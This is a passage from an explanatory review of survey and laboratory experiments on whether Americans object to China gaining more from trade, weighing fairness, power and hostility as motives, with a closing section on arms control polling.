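Mutz and Kim had found that opposition to a partner's gains came mostly from people who tend to be Republicans, so Yeung and Quek excluded Republicans and reanalyzed the groups that rated removing limits on China. Average support among the remaining 297 people still fell from 4.71 to 4.13, a drop that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Concern about China gaining more therefore extended beyond Republicans.

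If the 138 Republicans made up a similar share of both groups, these figures imply that their average fell by roughly 1.0, from about 3.7 to about 2.7. That is larger than the drop among everyone else, but with so few Republicans the difference could easily be due to chance. The parties differed more sharply in an experiment that the political scientists Gadarian and McDowell ran in autumn 2018, where the distribution of losses from a trade war affected Republicans' support but not Democrats'. Race may also matter. *Fairness According to Whom*, a 2025 survey experiment, found that Black Americans were less concerned than white Americans about the United States falling behind in trade.

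### Behind, level or ahead

Yeung and Quek conclude that, when both sides gain, "people want to gain more than their foreign trade partner". Their design supports a weaker claim, that people dislike gaining less, because no group read that the two countries would gain equally or that the United States would gain more.

An American might want the United States to gain at least as much as China, or to gain more. Either preference would lower support for a deal in which China gains more, but only the second would raise support when the United States goes from an equal gain to a larger one. Two more groups, one reading about equal gains and one about a larger American gain, could have distinguished the two preferences. An experiment on tariff cuts by Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun included such deals and, as Quek and Yeung describe it, found that Americans supported balanced deals about as much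 as ones that favoured the United States.

The 2018 experiment did not ask participants to give anything up, so it provides little evidence of how much people would sacrifice to keep China from gaining more. Its wording may also have softened their reaction, because the vignettes described the welfare of Chinese citizens and did not mention the Chinese government or its power. It is easier to accept Chinese families getting richer than the Chinese state getting stronger. Yeung and Quek suggest testing whether a text about countries would produce different results, and they also recommend studying relative gains outside trade.

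### Later experiments

Quek and Yeung expect relative gains to affect American opinion more today, because worries about China's rise have grown since 2018, but they note that they would have to repeat the experiment to get an exact answer. In April and May 2023 they ran a different experiment, with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese, in which they specified in numbers what each country gives and gets.

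Respondents imagined that it was 2025 and the two countries were in a trade war costly to both. One country then lifted its tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other responded by lifting tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or by lifting none. Respondents judged how their own country had handled the situation. The table shows the share of Americans who approved.

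| First to act | US lifts tariffs on Chinese goods worth | China lifts tariffs on US goods worth | Americans who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 billion | $150 billion | 77% |
| United States | $100 billion | $100 billion | 79% |
| United States | $100 billion | $50 billion | 63% |
| United States | $100 billion | None | 60% |
| China | $150 billion | $100 billion | 67% |
| China | $100 billion | $100 billion | 72% |
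| China | $50 billion | $100 billion | 69% |
| China | None | $100 billion | 45% |

The deal in the last row was the least popular, although it gives the United States $100 billion of tariff relief for nothing in return. If Americans mainly wanted to come out ahead, it should have been among the most popular. Approval was also no higher when China lifted tariffs on $150 billion of goods than when it matched the American figure, even though the larger amount is better for the United States in both absolute and relative terms.

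Americans objected when China gave back less than it received. Approval was 16 points lower when China lifted tariffs on $50 billion of goods instead of $100 billion. The drop may not reflect a concern for relative gains, because the United States also received half as much relief, which would disappoint even a person who cared only about absolute gains.

China also comes out $50 billion ahead in another row, where it lifts tariffs on $100 billion of American goods and the United States lifts them on $150 billion of Chinese goods. Approval of that deal was only about 5 points lower than for an even exchange, and chance could explain the difference. Americans may care about how China got ahead as well as how far ahead it is. They seem to mind China's advantage less when their own government chose to give more than when China chose to give less. The comparison is imperfect because the United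 States gets $100 billion of tariff relief in this row and $50 billion in the other.

Quek and Yeung asked people who disapproved to explain why. When the United States gave back only half of what China had given, 58 Americans disapproved, and 50 of them gave an explanation that could be interpreted. Of these, 32 complained of inequality or unfairness, although the imbalance favored the United States. Most of the others opposed trade with China in principle.

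Nationalism mattered again, though Quek and Yeung now measured it by asking how superior people thought their country was to others. American nationalists approved about equally whatever the United States did in response to China. The low approval for giving nothing back came mainly from less nationalistic Americans. Republicans approved less than Democrats in every version, but they also preferred some response to none.

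The 2023 experiment differs too much from the 2018 one to count as a repeat. People were judging their government's conduct in an exchange, where a separate norm of returning favours applies. That norm may matter less for a trade deal signed in one step. The 2023 experiment also had no group that considered a trade war in which neither side lifted any tariffs. Still, it suggests that the 2018 result depends partly on how a deal comes about, which the 2018 text did not explain.

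In *Power and Cooperation* (2022), Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger surveyed 4,394 people in the United States and China between December 2020 and February 2021. They varied what they told respondents about how the power of the two countries was likely to change, and asked whether they supported a trade agreement with the other country. The results supported their prediction that people in a rising power would be more willing to trade with the other country than people in a declining one. An American's reaction to China gaining more from a deal may therefore depend on whether they think China is already catching up. Yeung and Quek did not try to change their respondents' existing views on that question.

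## Who would accept a loss so that the other country loses more?

On average, Yeung and Quek's respondents liked import limits less when the limits did more harm abroad. Some Americans have the opposite preference, and a 2013 experiment by Mutz and Kim helps identify them.

The participants came from a panel that the polling company GfK had recruited at random from the whole population. In October 2013, 3,170 panel members answered questions about trade and their general attitudes. In December, 2,350 of them took part in the experiment, unaware that it was connected to the earlier survey.

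Each person read about one trade policy and rated it on a four-point scale. Under the policy, either the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, the United States lost jobs and the partner gained them, or both gained. Mutz and Kim combined these three patterns with seven sizes of gain and loss, some as lopsided as one American job against 1,000 jobs abroad. The text never named the partner, so the experiment did not measure attitudes toward China in particular.

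Support was 69% higher, or about 1.1 points, when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. The partner's outcome made no detectable difference on average. In the two versions where the United States gained jobs, average support was 2.78 and 2.74, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three (p = 0.64). The published test implies a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the true difference could still be as large as 0.2 points, about a fifth of the effect of changing American losses to gains.

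Most respondents would not give up American jobs to help foreigners either. In the most lopsided version of the policy, the United States lost one job and the partner country gained 1,000, and 78% of the people who read that version opposed it. If they took the numbers at face value, they valued a foreign job at less than a thousandth of an American one.

### Opposite preferences that cancel out

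Although the averages were equal, preferences differed with social dominance orientation, which Mutz and Kim had measured in October. When they divided the sample at the median, people below it preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner, even though the American gain was the same.

Beliefs about trade divided the sample in a similar way. Half the respondents had said in October that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other, which Mutz and Kim counted as a zero-sum belief. These respondents strongly preferred the policy under which the partner lost jobs.

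Social dominance orientation and zero-sum belief were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so they mostly pick out different people. Mutz and Kim put both into one statistical model with interaction terms, which measure how much the effect of one thing depends on another. Here they show how a person's reaction to the partner's gain depends on that person's attitudes:

effect of the partner gaining instead of losing = 1.80 − 3.43 × social dominance − 0.59 × zero-sum belief

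Zero-sum belief is coded as 1 for people who hold it and 0 for everyone else. Social dominance appears to run from 0 to 1, judging by the size of the coefficients. A positive result means the person is more likely to give the policy a high rating when the partner gains, and a negative result means the reverse. Results are in log odds, so a result of 1.80 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about six.

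| Social dominance | Effect without a zero-sum belief | Effect with a zero-sum belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.80 | +1.22 |
| 0.25 | +0.94 | +0.36 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.77 | −1.36 |
| 1 | −1.63 | −2.21 |

People in the middle of the social dominance scale hardly care about the other country's outcome unless they also see trade as zero-sum. If they do, a gain for the other country lowers the odds of a higher rating by about 40%. People near the bottom of the scale prefer that both countries gain, whether or not they see trade as zero-sum.

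Republicans were more supportive of trade than Democrats when the United States gained and the partner lost, while Democrats were more supportive when both gained. Mutz and Kim connect this to social dominance orientation, which tends to be higher among Republicans. But Democrats also care about their country's relative position. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2022) reports that reading about American decline relative to a trading partner made Democrats less supportive of trade too, though the effect was considerably stronger among Republicans and independents.

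The results for zero-sum belief are harder to interpret than those for social dominance, because a zero-sum belief is an opinion about how trade works and does not necessarily mean wanting to be ahead. Someone who thinks that one country's new jobs must come from another may not believe a text in which both countries gain jobs. Respondents in general thought the United States gained more when the partner lost, even though Mutz and Kim had kept the American gain the same. Some respondents who preferred the partner's loss may therefore have wanted what they thought was a larger American gain.

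The measure also mixes the belief that trade is zero-sum with the belief that America is losing. Of the whole sample, 50% said that trade helped employment in partner countries and hurt it at home, while under 1% said the reverse. Almost everyone Mutz and Kim counted as zero-sum therefore also had a grievance about trade. Someone with that grievance might like to see the partner country lose because it would seem to make up for America's losses.

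### Who sees trade as zero-sum?

In 2013, people with a zero-sum belief tended to be Republican, white, older, well educated and well paid. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern among about 20,400 Americans surveyed between 2020 and 2023. Democrats agreed more than Republicans did that when one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. On an index combining this question with similar ones about ethnic groups, income classes and non-citizens, older people and, in general, more educated people were less zero-sum, while the poorest households were more zero-sum.

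The wording of the questions may explain much of the conflict. Republicans were more zero-sum than Democrats on one of the four questions Chinoy and colleagues asked, which was whether economic progress by people without American citizenship comes at the expense of citizens. Americans are the losers in that question, as they were in nearly all the zero-sum answers Mutz and Kim recorded. The trade question from Chinoy and colleagues does not mention the United States. Democrats may be more likely to agree that trade has winners and losers in general, while Republicans may be more likely to agree that America is the loser.

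Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and American trade politics also changed a great deal between 2013 and 2020. Party doesn't predict an individual's beliefs well. Chinoy and colleagues found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was small compared with the differences within each party.

Social dominance orientation and zero-sum belief do not predict every competitive attitude to trade. In mid-2025, Zhang and Zu asked about 2,500 Americans what trade balance their country should have (*Why Mercantilism*, 2025). Neither trait predicted whether they wanted a trade surplus (more exports than imports), but nationalism and concern for the country's international influence did. A surplus is not the same as a relative gain, since both countries can benefit from unbalanced trade. Still, researchers who want to find the Americans most concerned about a rival's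 gains should probably measure nationalism as well.

### Losing $100 billion so that China loses $500 billion

In Mutz and Kim's experiment, hurting the partner required no American sacrifice, so no respondent could make Vladimir's choice. Many respondents liked a policy better when foreigners also gained, but few would give up one American job for 1,000 foreign ones. The wish to see a partner lose might also fade if it required American losses.

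Gadarian and McDowell (2019) came closer to testing this with an experiment in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey, in autumn 2018. The 576 respondents read that members of Congress from both parties were considering trade sanctions against a country because of its unfair trade practices, and that the country would retaliate, leading to a trade war. Gadarian and McDowell randomly varied the country (Canada, China or Mexico) and which of three sets of losses the trade war would cause. The table shows the losses for China and the value of each outcome under the formula from the first section.

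| Fall in US exports to China | Fall in Chinese exports to the US | Value to an American |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $5 billion | −25 + 5k |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | −50 + 50k |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | −100 + 500k |

Respondents rated the sanctions from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Republicans who read that a trade war would cost the United States $100 billion and China $500 billion rated the sanctions 0.72 points higher than those who read that it would cost the United States $25 billion and China $5 billion, even though the American loss was four times as large. The size of the losses made no measurable difference to Democrats' ratings.

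Taken literally, the result looks like a choice to accept a loss so that China loses more. Moving from the smallest losses to the largest costs the United States another $75 billion and China another $495 billion. A person should prefer the larger losses only if k is above 75 ÷ 495, or about 0.15, meaning they would give up more than about 15 cents for each dollar China loses. Gadarian and McDowell conclude that Republicans will accept large export losses as long as China suffers more.

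The statistical evidence for that conclusion is thin. With three countries and three sets of losses, the experiment had nine groups of about 64 people. If a third of them were Republicans, the key comparison was between two groups of about 21 Republicans. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.1, which is typical for a five-point scale, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 1.4.

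Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 21 people on each side, a difference must be at least about 0.7 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3, the experiment would detect it only about one time in eight, and the measured difference would then be more than twice the true one. The experiment also allows 18 comparisons (two parties, three countries and three pairs of scenarios), so about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the losses had no effect on anybody. Gadarian and McDowell described the experiment in a post on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva* and do not appear to have published a fuller version with the averages for each group.

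Even if the difference is real, Republicans may not have accepted a loss in order to hurt China. The American loss, the Chinese loss and the gap between them all changed at once, so we can't tell which one people reacted to. The sanctions were meant to punish unfair trade practices, and China has more reason to give in if it stands to lose $500 billion than if it stands to lose $5 billion. A Republican who cared only about American gains could therefore accept a larger loss now in exchange for a better deal later.

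The respondents' general enthusiasm for sanctions fits this explanation. Under the formula, only someone with a k above 5 would prefer a trade war that costs the United States 25 and China 5 to no trade war. Such a person would give up $5 to cost China $1, far more than laboratory games suggest people would give up. Yet Republicans rated the sanctions 3.8 on average across the three countries, well above the midpoint of 3, so most of them probably saw some benefit not counted in the stated losses.

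Gadarian and McDowell described the losses as falls in exports, which creates a further problem. Chinese exports to the United States are American imports, and many Americans think imports destroy jobs at home. Zhang and Zu classify 35% of their American respondents as mercantilists, who view exports clearly more favourably than imports. A mercantilist might see a $500 billion fall in Chinese exports as good for the United States. The scenario with the largest losses would improve the American trade balance by $400 billion, while the one with the smallest losses would worsen it by $20 billion.

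Each respondent also saw only one scenario, so nobody chose a loss of $100 billion over a loss of $25 billion. Most people have little sense of whether $100 billion is a lot for the American economy, but anyone can see that $500 billion is more than $100 billion. People who support the third scenario on its own might hesitate if they knew a cheaper trade war was available.

A better experiment would vary each country's loss separately, first holding the American loss at $50 billion and then holding the Chinese loss fixed. Researchers would describe the losses as national income instead of exports, and tell respondents that the sanctions would not change China's behaviour. They would also need several hundred Republicans to read about China alone.

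### What people say about the cost of tariffs

For several years, pollsters have also asked Americans, in looser terms, whether they would accept the costs of economic conflict with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asks whether they favour significantly reducing trade with China even if this leads to greater costs for American consumers. In 2020, 54% of Americans and 70% of Republicans were in favour, according to CSIS (2020). Overall support was 57% a year later, according to the Council's *Americans and US-China Trade Relations* (2021).

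By spring 2026 it had fallen to 34%, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). The figure was 59% among Republicans, 28% among independents and 21% among Democrats. Among Republicans, 66% of those who identified with Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted the reductions, compared with 47% of the rest.

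People who say yes to this question may have different reasons for accepting the cost. In 2021, 58% of Americans thought trade with China weakened national security, and others may have hoped to bring factories home. Support has fallen since then, perhaps because people are less willing to accept the cost once they have experienced it. In 2026, 76% said that tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for the American cost of living. But views of China also softened over those years, which would reduce support too.

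The 2026 surveys give a rough range for the share of Americans who support tariffs they believe are harmful. 38% wanted higher tariffs on Chinese imports, and 66% said the tariffs had been bad for the American economy. These figures add up to 104%, so at least 4% must have held both views, and as many as 38% could have. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so even the 4% minimum is uncertain.

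Among Republicans, 74% wanted higher tariffs, but 64% also thought the tariffs had been good for the American economy. Most Republican supporters of tariffs therefore seem to think that the United States gains while China loses, not that they are making a sacrifice. Somewhere between 10% and 36% of Republicans wanted higher tariffs without believing that the existing ones had helped the economy.

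Seventy percent of Republicans also supported a deal to lower tariffs in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods. At least 44% of Republicans must therefore have favoured both higher tariffs and a deal to lower them, which makes sense if they see tariffs as a bargaining tool. Someone who mainly wanted to keep China down would have less reason to support that deal.

People who fear China are not always the strongest supporters of economic conflict with it. In a 2021 online survey, Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists*, asked 1,015 Americans how their opinion of the 2018 tariffs had changed. People who were more worried about war with China had become less supportive, while those who thought the tariffs had helped the American economy or themselves personally had become more supportive. If Americans backed the tariffs mainly because they would accept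 a loss to weaken a dangerous rival, the people most afraid of war should have been the most likely to keep supporting them. However, respondents had to recall their earlier opinions, and people often remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

Experiments on tariffs and trade have mostly varied what people are told about the costs and benefits to their own country. Morning Consult, a polling company, gave some respondents estimates of what various tariffs would cost American consumers, including a 60% tariff on Chinese goods. This can show how sensitive people are to the cost, but not how much they would pay for a given amount of harm to China. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both the cost to Americans and the harm to China.

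Such an experiment would need careful wording, because a text that describes American gains can make people think of a rival even if it doesn't mention one. *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* reports experiments on Americans from 2018 to 2022 in which telling people about the benefits of trade made them more protectionist. The information seems to have reminded them, particularly politically engaged Republicans, of competition for jobs and of China.

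### How many people would pay?

The number of people who would accept an American loss to impose a larger one on China must be smaller than the number who would welcome the Chinese loss if America lost nothing. In Mutz and Kim's experiment, about as many people preferred that an unnamed partner lose as preferred that it gain, so those who preferred a loss may have been about half of the public. The share could be higher for China.

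Taken at face value, Gadarian and McDowell's result gives a rough estimate of how many Americans would accept a loss so that the other country loses more. Republicans rated the costlier trade war 0.72 points higher on average, on a five-point scale. No one can move more than four points, so at least 18% of Republicans must have rated it higher. If each of them moved only one point, the share would have to be 72%. Republicans are about a third of the population, so this is between 6% and 24% of Americans. The tariff polls are consistent with anything from 4% to 38%, and about 16% of the students in Los Angeles made Vladimir's choice with a university's money.

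A reasonable guess is that between one in twenty and one in four Americans would accept a loss so that China loses more, and that most of them are Republicans. The lower end is more likely if Republicans in 2018 expected the sanctions to work. The share also depends on the price. In Gadarian and McDowell's scenarios it was about 15 cents for each dollar China lost, and fewer people would presumably pay 50 cents.

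## Is the objection to China gaining more about fairness, power or hostility?

An American who likes a trade deal less when China gains more from it may think the split is unfair, worry that the deal strengthens a rival, or dislike China. The reason affects which agreements Americans would accept. People who object to unfairness should accept a deal that treats both countries equally. People who worry about Chinese power could still object to equal terms if those terms let China catch up, and would want the deal to protect the American lead. People who dislike China may refuse both deals because both are still with China.

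People motivated by fairness, power or hostility would all lower their rating on reading that China gains more than the United States, so the drop that Yeung and Quek measured in 2018 could reflect any of the three motives. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary something else, such as which country gains more, which country is rising or who the partner is.

### Fairness without any thought of power

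Suppose one trade deal cuts foreign tariffs by 10% and American tariffs by 20%, while another cuts both by 5%. Brutger and Rathbun use this example in *Fair Play?*, an early version of their 2021 article, to show how fairness can lead people to turn down a gain. Someone who cares only about American exporters should choose the first deal, which opens foreign markets further. Someone who wants equal treatment may choose the second, giving up 5 points of foreign tariff cuts so that the other country gets 15 points less. In the formula from the first section, that choice looks like a k above one third. But a person who cares about fairness would also dislike the reverse deal, in which foreigners cut tariffs by 20% and Americans by 10%, which no positive k explains.

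Brutger and Rathbun ran two survey experiments on several thousand Americans. The first compared deals in which the United States conceded more than its trading partner, the same amount or less. Respondents supported the equal deal as much as the one that favoured the United States, and they rated the equal deal the fairest of the three. Support was lower when the United States conceded more, and judgements of fairness accounted for the difference.

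Across all three versions of the deal, the pattern looks less like a concern for power. Someone who wants to protect American power should like the deal that favoured the United States best, and on average respondents didn't. If the experiment had left out that deal, as Yeung and Quek's did, the result would have looked like a concern for relative gains, since support fell when the other country came out ahead.

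Respondents did not give the deal that favoured the United States the highest fairness rating, as they would have if "fair" only meant "good for America". This is evidence against the objection that people call a deal unfair because they already dislike it. Their judgments were still somewhat biased, because they thought it more unfair for the United States to concede more than for the partner to do so. Brutger and Rathbun call this "myopic fairness", and it resembles Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people mind being behind more than being ahead.

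The second experiment varied the trade balance and how productive each country's workers were. This introduced equity, the idea that people should get out in proportion to what they put in. Respondents thought balanced trade between equally productive workforces was fairest. They disliked an American trade deficit most, and thought it no fairer when American workers were less productive. But they thought an American surplus was fairer when American workers were more productive. Americans thus accepted merit as a reason for their own country's advantage but not for another country's. An argument that China has earned its larger share would probably not persuade many of them.

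People who favour international cooperation rated equal outcomes as considerably fairer than outcomes that favoured the United States. People with a strong attachment to their nation also rated equal outcomes as fairer, but by a smaller margin.

"Equal terms" can mean equal rules or equal results, and the distinction matters if China would do better under the same rules. Brutger and Rathbun collected 584 presidential references to "fair trade" since 1948, but only 96 were specific enough to classify. Of these, 88 concerned unequal treatment, such as closed foreign markets, and 3 concerned unequal trade balances. If the public means what presidents mean, many people might accept a larger Chinese gain under rules that bind both countries. But respondents in the second experiment also objected to deficits, even without any mention of unequal rules.

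Americans seem to care about fairness even in a dispute with a military rival. In a 2016 study by Gottfried and Trager, which Brutger and Rathbun describe, Americans were asked about a hypothetical territorial dispute with Russia and generally preferred to divide the territory equally. The equal split got slightly more support than one tilted towards the United States. Territory is close to a pure case of the fixed good discussed earlier, so if power were most people's main concern, the tilted split should have been clearly more popular.

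### What changes when the other country is catching up

Those experiments varied the terms of an agreement. In the survey experiment introduced earlier, from *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024) looked for a concern about power in another way, by keeping the agreement the same and changing the balance of power around it. They expected people in a rising power to be keener on trade because their country gains influence over world politics, including the rules of trade.

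Respondents in both countries rated a trade agreement that their government was considering. A control group read nothing about power, while the other groups read a forecast and saw a graph of the two economies from 2000 to 2030. The table gives average support, as reported in the 2022 working paper, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Forecast | Americans | Chinese |
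|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country rises relative to an unnamed country | No clear change | No clear change |
| Own country declines relative to an unnamed country | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | About 0.6 |

The fall among Americans from 0.7 to 0.1 took them from mild support to near neutrality, a substantial effect for a short text and a graph. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as an 86% drop, which sounds as though nearly all the supporters left. The percentage is so large because the scale puts zero at the neutral point. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would fall from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16%.

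The forecast about an unnamed country is the better evidence about power, since it cut American support by 0.3 without any mention of China. About 18% of Americans said they had thought of China anyway, but Nguyen and colleagues got much the same results without them. The averages leave out the 27% of Americans who answered "don't know" about the agreement.

News that the United States would extend its lead made no clear difference to support for trade. Americans in the control group may already have assumed their country would stay ahead, in which case the forecast added no new information. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the explanation could be loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Either way, Americans seem to become concerned when their country's lead is in danger.

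The experiment also asked respondents whether their country would gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years. In a statistical analysis, this expectation accounts for 97% of the difference in support between the rising and declining groups in the United States, and 63% in China. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both people's expectations and their support for trade. If it is right, many Americans turned against the agreement because they expected their own country to lose in absolute terms, which someone with a k of zero would also object to.

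### Refusing a good offer from a partner about to get stronger

A laboratory game shows how a player who doesn't care about the other side's earnings can still have a reason to resist its rise. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), 72 students bargained in pairs over a $1 prize in each round. One student proposed a split. The other could accept it, or refuse and force a lottery whose winner kept the whole prize in that round and every later one. A refusal cost both players 20 cents.

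The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. In one version, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, which gives an average of 3.33 rounds. The responder's expected earnings in that version are:

Refuse in the first round: 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.20 = $2.13

Accept the whole first dollar: 1 + 0.7 × (0.3 × 3.33 − 0.20) = $1.56

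The bracket in the second line is what the responder can expect to get once the proposer has become stronger. The proposer then only has to offer as much as the responder would expect to get from fighting, which is a lottery with poor odds. The responder should therefore refuse even an offer of the entire first dollar. The proposer would like to promise generous splits later, but nothing in the game makes that promise binding. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

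In the other version, the game had only a 30% chance of continuing. Refusing was worth $0.80, and the responder should have accepted any offer above about 73 cents. Once the students had some experience of the game, they refused 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was unlikely to. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about 8% of the time. Among offers of at least half the prize, the gap was wider and statistically clearer, at 61% against 45%. When the game was unlikely to continue, students refused far more often than the theory predicts for a good offer, but many of the offers were too low to accept.

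The players were anonymous and had no nationality, so hostility to a foreign country can't explain the difference. Unfair offers occurred in both versions, but the versions differed in how long a responder expected to face the stronger partner. The shift in power was the same in both, so the game doesn't show how people react to larger or smaller shifts.

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley varied the size of the shift in power in a survey experiment with 1,372 Americans in the winter of 2013–14. They read about an island that the United States shared with another country. The other country was going to become either slightly or much more powerful, and it proposed taking a small part of the American territory. Rejecting the proposal risked a conflict, but more respondents rejected it when the other country was going to become much more powerful. This difference disappeared when the text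 added that both countries would publicly agree to the new division.

When respondents explained their answers in their own words, the most common theme was that the United States should use its strength before losing it, though many wrote about the money and lives that could be lost or wanted to look for a diplomatic solution. The public agreement made people less likely to write about future exploitation, even though under the strict logic of the laboratory game, a promise with nothing to enforce it should have made no difference. Many people seem to expect countries to keep their word, or at least to face some consequence for breaking it.

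In a companion experiment, 1,388 other Americans read that the United States had recently become the stronger of the two countries. Most did not want to take more of the island, although the text said that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division. In a separate test without that line, Tingley found no support for taking more. Americans thus feared that a rising country would take advantage of its strength, but mostly did not want their own country to do so. Their judgements of fairness show the same double standard.

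### Does the name China matter by itself?

When the forecast named China as the country overtaking the United States, American support was another 0.3 points lower than when the rival was unnamed, or about 8% of the scale's length. Among Yeung and Quek's respondents who read only the basic text about removing import limits, the gap between China and Country X was also about 8% of the scale.

Some of this penalty may be an objection about fairness, and some may be fear of Chinese power, rather than hostility. The name "China" also brings to mind a large economy, a powerful army and years of complaints about trade. According to Bulman, 62% of Americans told Gallup in 2018 that China traded unfairly, the worst rating any American trading partner had received.

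The Chinese half of the survey gives a cleaner comparison. Chinese respondents who read that their country would overtake the United States were less supportive of an agreement than the control group, though the same kind of news about an unnamed country had not reduced their support. Fear of falling behind should not cause this drop, because their own country was pulling ahead. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to tension between the two countries. Some respondents may also have expected the United States to retaliate for being overtaken, so dislike is not the only possible reason.

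The stronger reaction among Republicans was specific to China. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally to an unnamed rival, but when the text named China, support among Republicans was 0.9 points lower than among Republicans in the control group. Reactions were also stronger in places with high Chinese imports, where average support fell from 0.82 in the control group to 0.3 for an unnamed rival and to zero for China. The effects were smaller but still strong in places with fewer Chinese imports, so local job losses can't be the whole explanation.

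The average results don't fit well with hostility in the stronger sense of wanting China to be worse off. Yeung and Quek's respondents liked import limits less when the limits hurt China more, and they were no more eager to impose them on China than on Country X. Many Americans seem reluctant to do business with China but don't seem to want to hurt it. Better terms might not overcome that reluctance, but reluctant people would not necessarily support a costly effort to hold China back.

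### Fear of war can increase support for trade

People who see China as a danger could want less trade with it because trade pays for weapons, or more trade because countries that depend on each other have more to lose from a war. Bulman mentions a 2017 experiment by Carnegie and Gaikwad that compared the two arguments. People turned against trade that would increase an adversary's military capabilities. They gave less weight to the idea that trade keeps the peace, but for some it overcame their reluctance to trade with an adversary.

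In Bulman's own 2021 survey, which relied on recalled opinions, seeing a new Cold War between the two countries was associated with 15% less support for the tariffs, and an unfavourable view of China with 18% less. The second figure is especially hard to interpret because people who disliked China had supported the tariffs more in 2018, so their support had more room to fall.

Among people who feared war, those who believed that trade makes conflict less likely had turned against the tariffs, while those who didn't had probably become more supportive. People with these fears were also more likely to say that the main goal of trade policy should be to contain China or put political pressure on it, and less likely to choose jobs or growth. So some Americans want to restrain China but doubt that a trade war is a good way to do it.

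In a small experiment within the survey, some respondents read that academic studies had consistently found that countries which trade more are less likely to go to war. This made them more likely to agree that trade with China reduces the risk of conflict, and less supportive of the trade war. It had little effect on people who saw a new Cold War, who were already more likely to believe that trade reduces the risk. The experiment shows that a security argument can increase support for trade, but it did not vary how threatening China seemed, so it can't show that fear itself increases support.

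Americans have wanted more trade with a rival before. Bulman cites polls in which supporters of more trade with the Soviet Union outnumbered opponents two to one in the 1950s and six to one in the 1970s. But the two countries traded very little, so few Americans had lost a job to Soviet competition, and the Soviet economy was not overtaking the American economy through exports.

### Which predictions hold up?

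Fairness, power and hostility predict different reactions in three situations.

| Situation | Fairness | Power | Hostility to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally gains more than the United States | As strong an objection as to China | Little objection | Little objection |
| Both countries gain equally | At least as much support as when the United States gains more | Less support than when the United States gains more | Low support if the partner is China |
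| The United States has a large, secure lead | No weaker an objection to unequal gains | A weaker objection | No weaker an objection to China |

The evidence on equal gains supports the fairness explanation. Support was about the same for equal concessions as for concessions that favoured the United States, and Americans liked an equal split with Russia slightly more than a favourable one. Quek and Yeung's 2023 experiment on tariff cuts also supports this explanation. A minority may still want the United States to gain more, but they are either too few to noticeably change the averages or offset by people who dislike an unfair advantage.

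The evidence on the American lead mostly favours power. Americans became less willing to trade with a country that was about to overtake them, even when they didn't know which country it was. An objection based purely on the fairness of a deal should not depend on whether the other country is about to overtake. But a simple version of the power motive also predicts that news of a growing lead would increase support for trade, and it did not.

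There is little evidence about allies. The closest comparison is Country X in Yeung and Quek's experiment, where support fell about 40% as much as it did for China. If that estimate is right, about 40% of the objection to China applies to foreign countries in general, which suggests a concern for fairness, and the other 60% is specific to China. But the estimate for Country X is so imprecise that the general share could be almost nothing or most of the total.

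No experiment reviewed here varied both the split of the gains and the balance of power. Brutger and Rathbun changed the terms of a deal, while Nguyen and colleagues changed the forecast and said nothing about who would gain more from the agreement. Researchers could combine the two by telling some respondents that China will soon overtake the United States and others that the American lead is secure, then offering each group an equal deal or one that favours China. If the objection is about fairness, support should fall by the same amount in both groups when the deal favours China. If it is about power, support should fall further among people who expect China to overtake, and they should also like the equal deal less than the other group does. Hostility would lower the ratings of every deal with China by a similar amount, which researchers could check by offering the same deals with a large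 ally such as the European Union.

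## Does the same preference appear in arms control?

Realists expect people to mind a rival's gains more in security than in trade, because a rival can use a missile directly but must first turn export earnings into weapons. According to Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found a similar pattern among governments, with countries that are not major powers supporting arms control less when they face a stronger rival. If ordinary Americans reason this way, they should be wary of treaties that limit American weapons, and warier still of treaties that favour Russia or China. Pollsters have often tested the first prediction and found it wrong, but they have hardly tested the second.

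### Large majorities for limits

*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 American adults from September and October 2023. In the survey, 88% agreed that the United States should negotiate a nuclear arms control treaty with China. Support was about as high for negotiating with Russia on a replacement for New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Between 84% and 88% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported the talks with Russia, although it had invaded Ukraine the year before. But only 15% of respondents were sure what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it.

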